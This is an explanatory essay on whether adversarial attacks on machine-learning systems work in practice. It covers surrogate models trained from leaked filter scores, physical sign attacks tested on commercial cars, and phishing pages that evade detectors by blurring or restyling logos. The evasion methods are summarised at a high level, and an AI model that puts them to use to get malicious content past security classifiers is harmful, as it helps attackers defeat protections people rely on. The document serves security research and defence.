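An attacker can train an imperfect copy of a model, called a surrogate, from the model's answers without breaking into anything. Papernot and colleagues needed 800 queries to train useful surrogates for Amazon's and Google's digit classifiers. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked. They collected these scores, trained their own copy of the filter and used it to find words that improved a message's score.

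### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Cars that recognise traffic signs are a good test of how well secrecy protects a model, because their makers don't publish the models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early success, in which altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions, although the attackers had no access to its parameters.

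Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work more widely. They drove four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands, towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one each, which gave five pairs of car and recognised sign.

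Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues. All three had transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. They generated each attack using two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested 30 combinations three times each.

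| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate had also fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

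The tests took place in easy conditions, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The results don't show how the cars would perform at night or in traffic, when unaltered signs might also be harder for them to read.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that most of the cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign every time. Ordinary tracking software usually stores an object for three seconds at most, but these cars stored a sign until they had passed it.

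If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign from it is much harder. Suppose the car takes ten pictures of a stop sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign in each picture with probability 90%, independently of the others. The car needs to detect the sign only once, so the attack must work on all ten pictures, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps attacks that make a car see a sign that isn't there. If such an attack works on each picture with probability only 10%, it still succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

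When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with the model's parameters. The cars' memory can therefore protect them without any secrecy. But it can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without this memory also resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled did have it. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own models probably explain much of the rest.

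### What real attackers do

The examples so far all come from researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for evidence of real attacks. They found no incidents that resulted from adversarial examples or in which the attacker had used gradients. They did the search in 2022, so it doesn't cover later attacks.

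Apruzzese and colleagues also studied phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has counts of the tricks used in what appears to be the same case. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). These tricks fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detection system still identified the pages as phishing.

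A page with a blurred logo fits the broad definition of an adversarial example, because someone altered it to fool a model and it is still a phishing page. Real attackers therefore do use adversarial examples, but there is no evidence that they use the kind most researchers study, in which an algorithm computes the change.

Phishers also have to fool the person who sees the page, which limits what they can change. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed altered phishing pages to users and found that most deceived them about as well as unaltered ones. Spelling mistakes were more noticeable than larger visual changes, such as a new background.

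People can evade a detector without using gradients, even when they have to limit their queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a secret detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so a low query count doesn't necessarily mean an attack took little work. Apruzzese and colleagues found that research seldom measures that work. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

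Surveys of companies have found something similar. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied types of attack. All six could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that real ones would seldom have. In an earlier survey by Grosse's group, "Why do so?", practitioners mostly didn't see these attacks as a problem, according to Apruzzese and colleagues.

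### Why are there so few recorded attacks?

Adversarial attacks may be impractical, at least against software that watches network traffic for intruders. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes this view, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees. The 2026 paper argues that an outsider has neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it, and that network measurements depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. It adds that a real attacker would do better with simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

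A large system can also stop an attack that fools one of its models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early layers block attempts to send many queries, and the system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not be able to tell which change helped.

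The other explanation is that attackers have easier methods and that few people would notice the sophisticated ones. Blurring a logo takes seconds, and someone who is already getting enough phishing pages through has no reason to train a surrogate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a method between these two, in which an attacker makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, without computing gradients. Such an attack could produce much the same files as a gradient-based one, so an investigator might not be able to tell which method the attacker had used.

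The phishing study was also unlikely to find the strongest attacks, because it covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient-based attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the detector would have let such a page through without sending it to an expert. Public databases can also miss attacks, because they depend on victims noticing and reporting them. In 2024, Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports with new ones they had collected and still had only 32 security incidents involving AI of any kind.

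The better explanation depends on the system. For network intrusion detectors and the cars in Wang's tests, there is good evidence that published attacks are hard to use. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for online image services, because researchers have fooled commercial assistants with examples made without querying them, and attacks with queries have often cost only a few dollars. Criminals could copy these methods if they had a reason to, so the lack of reported attacks on these services is more likely due to a lack of motive or detection. Despite the title of their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they couldn't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.
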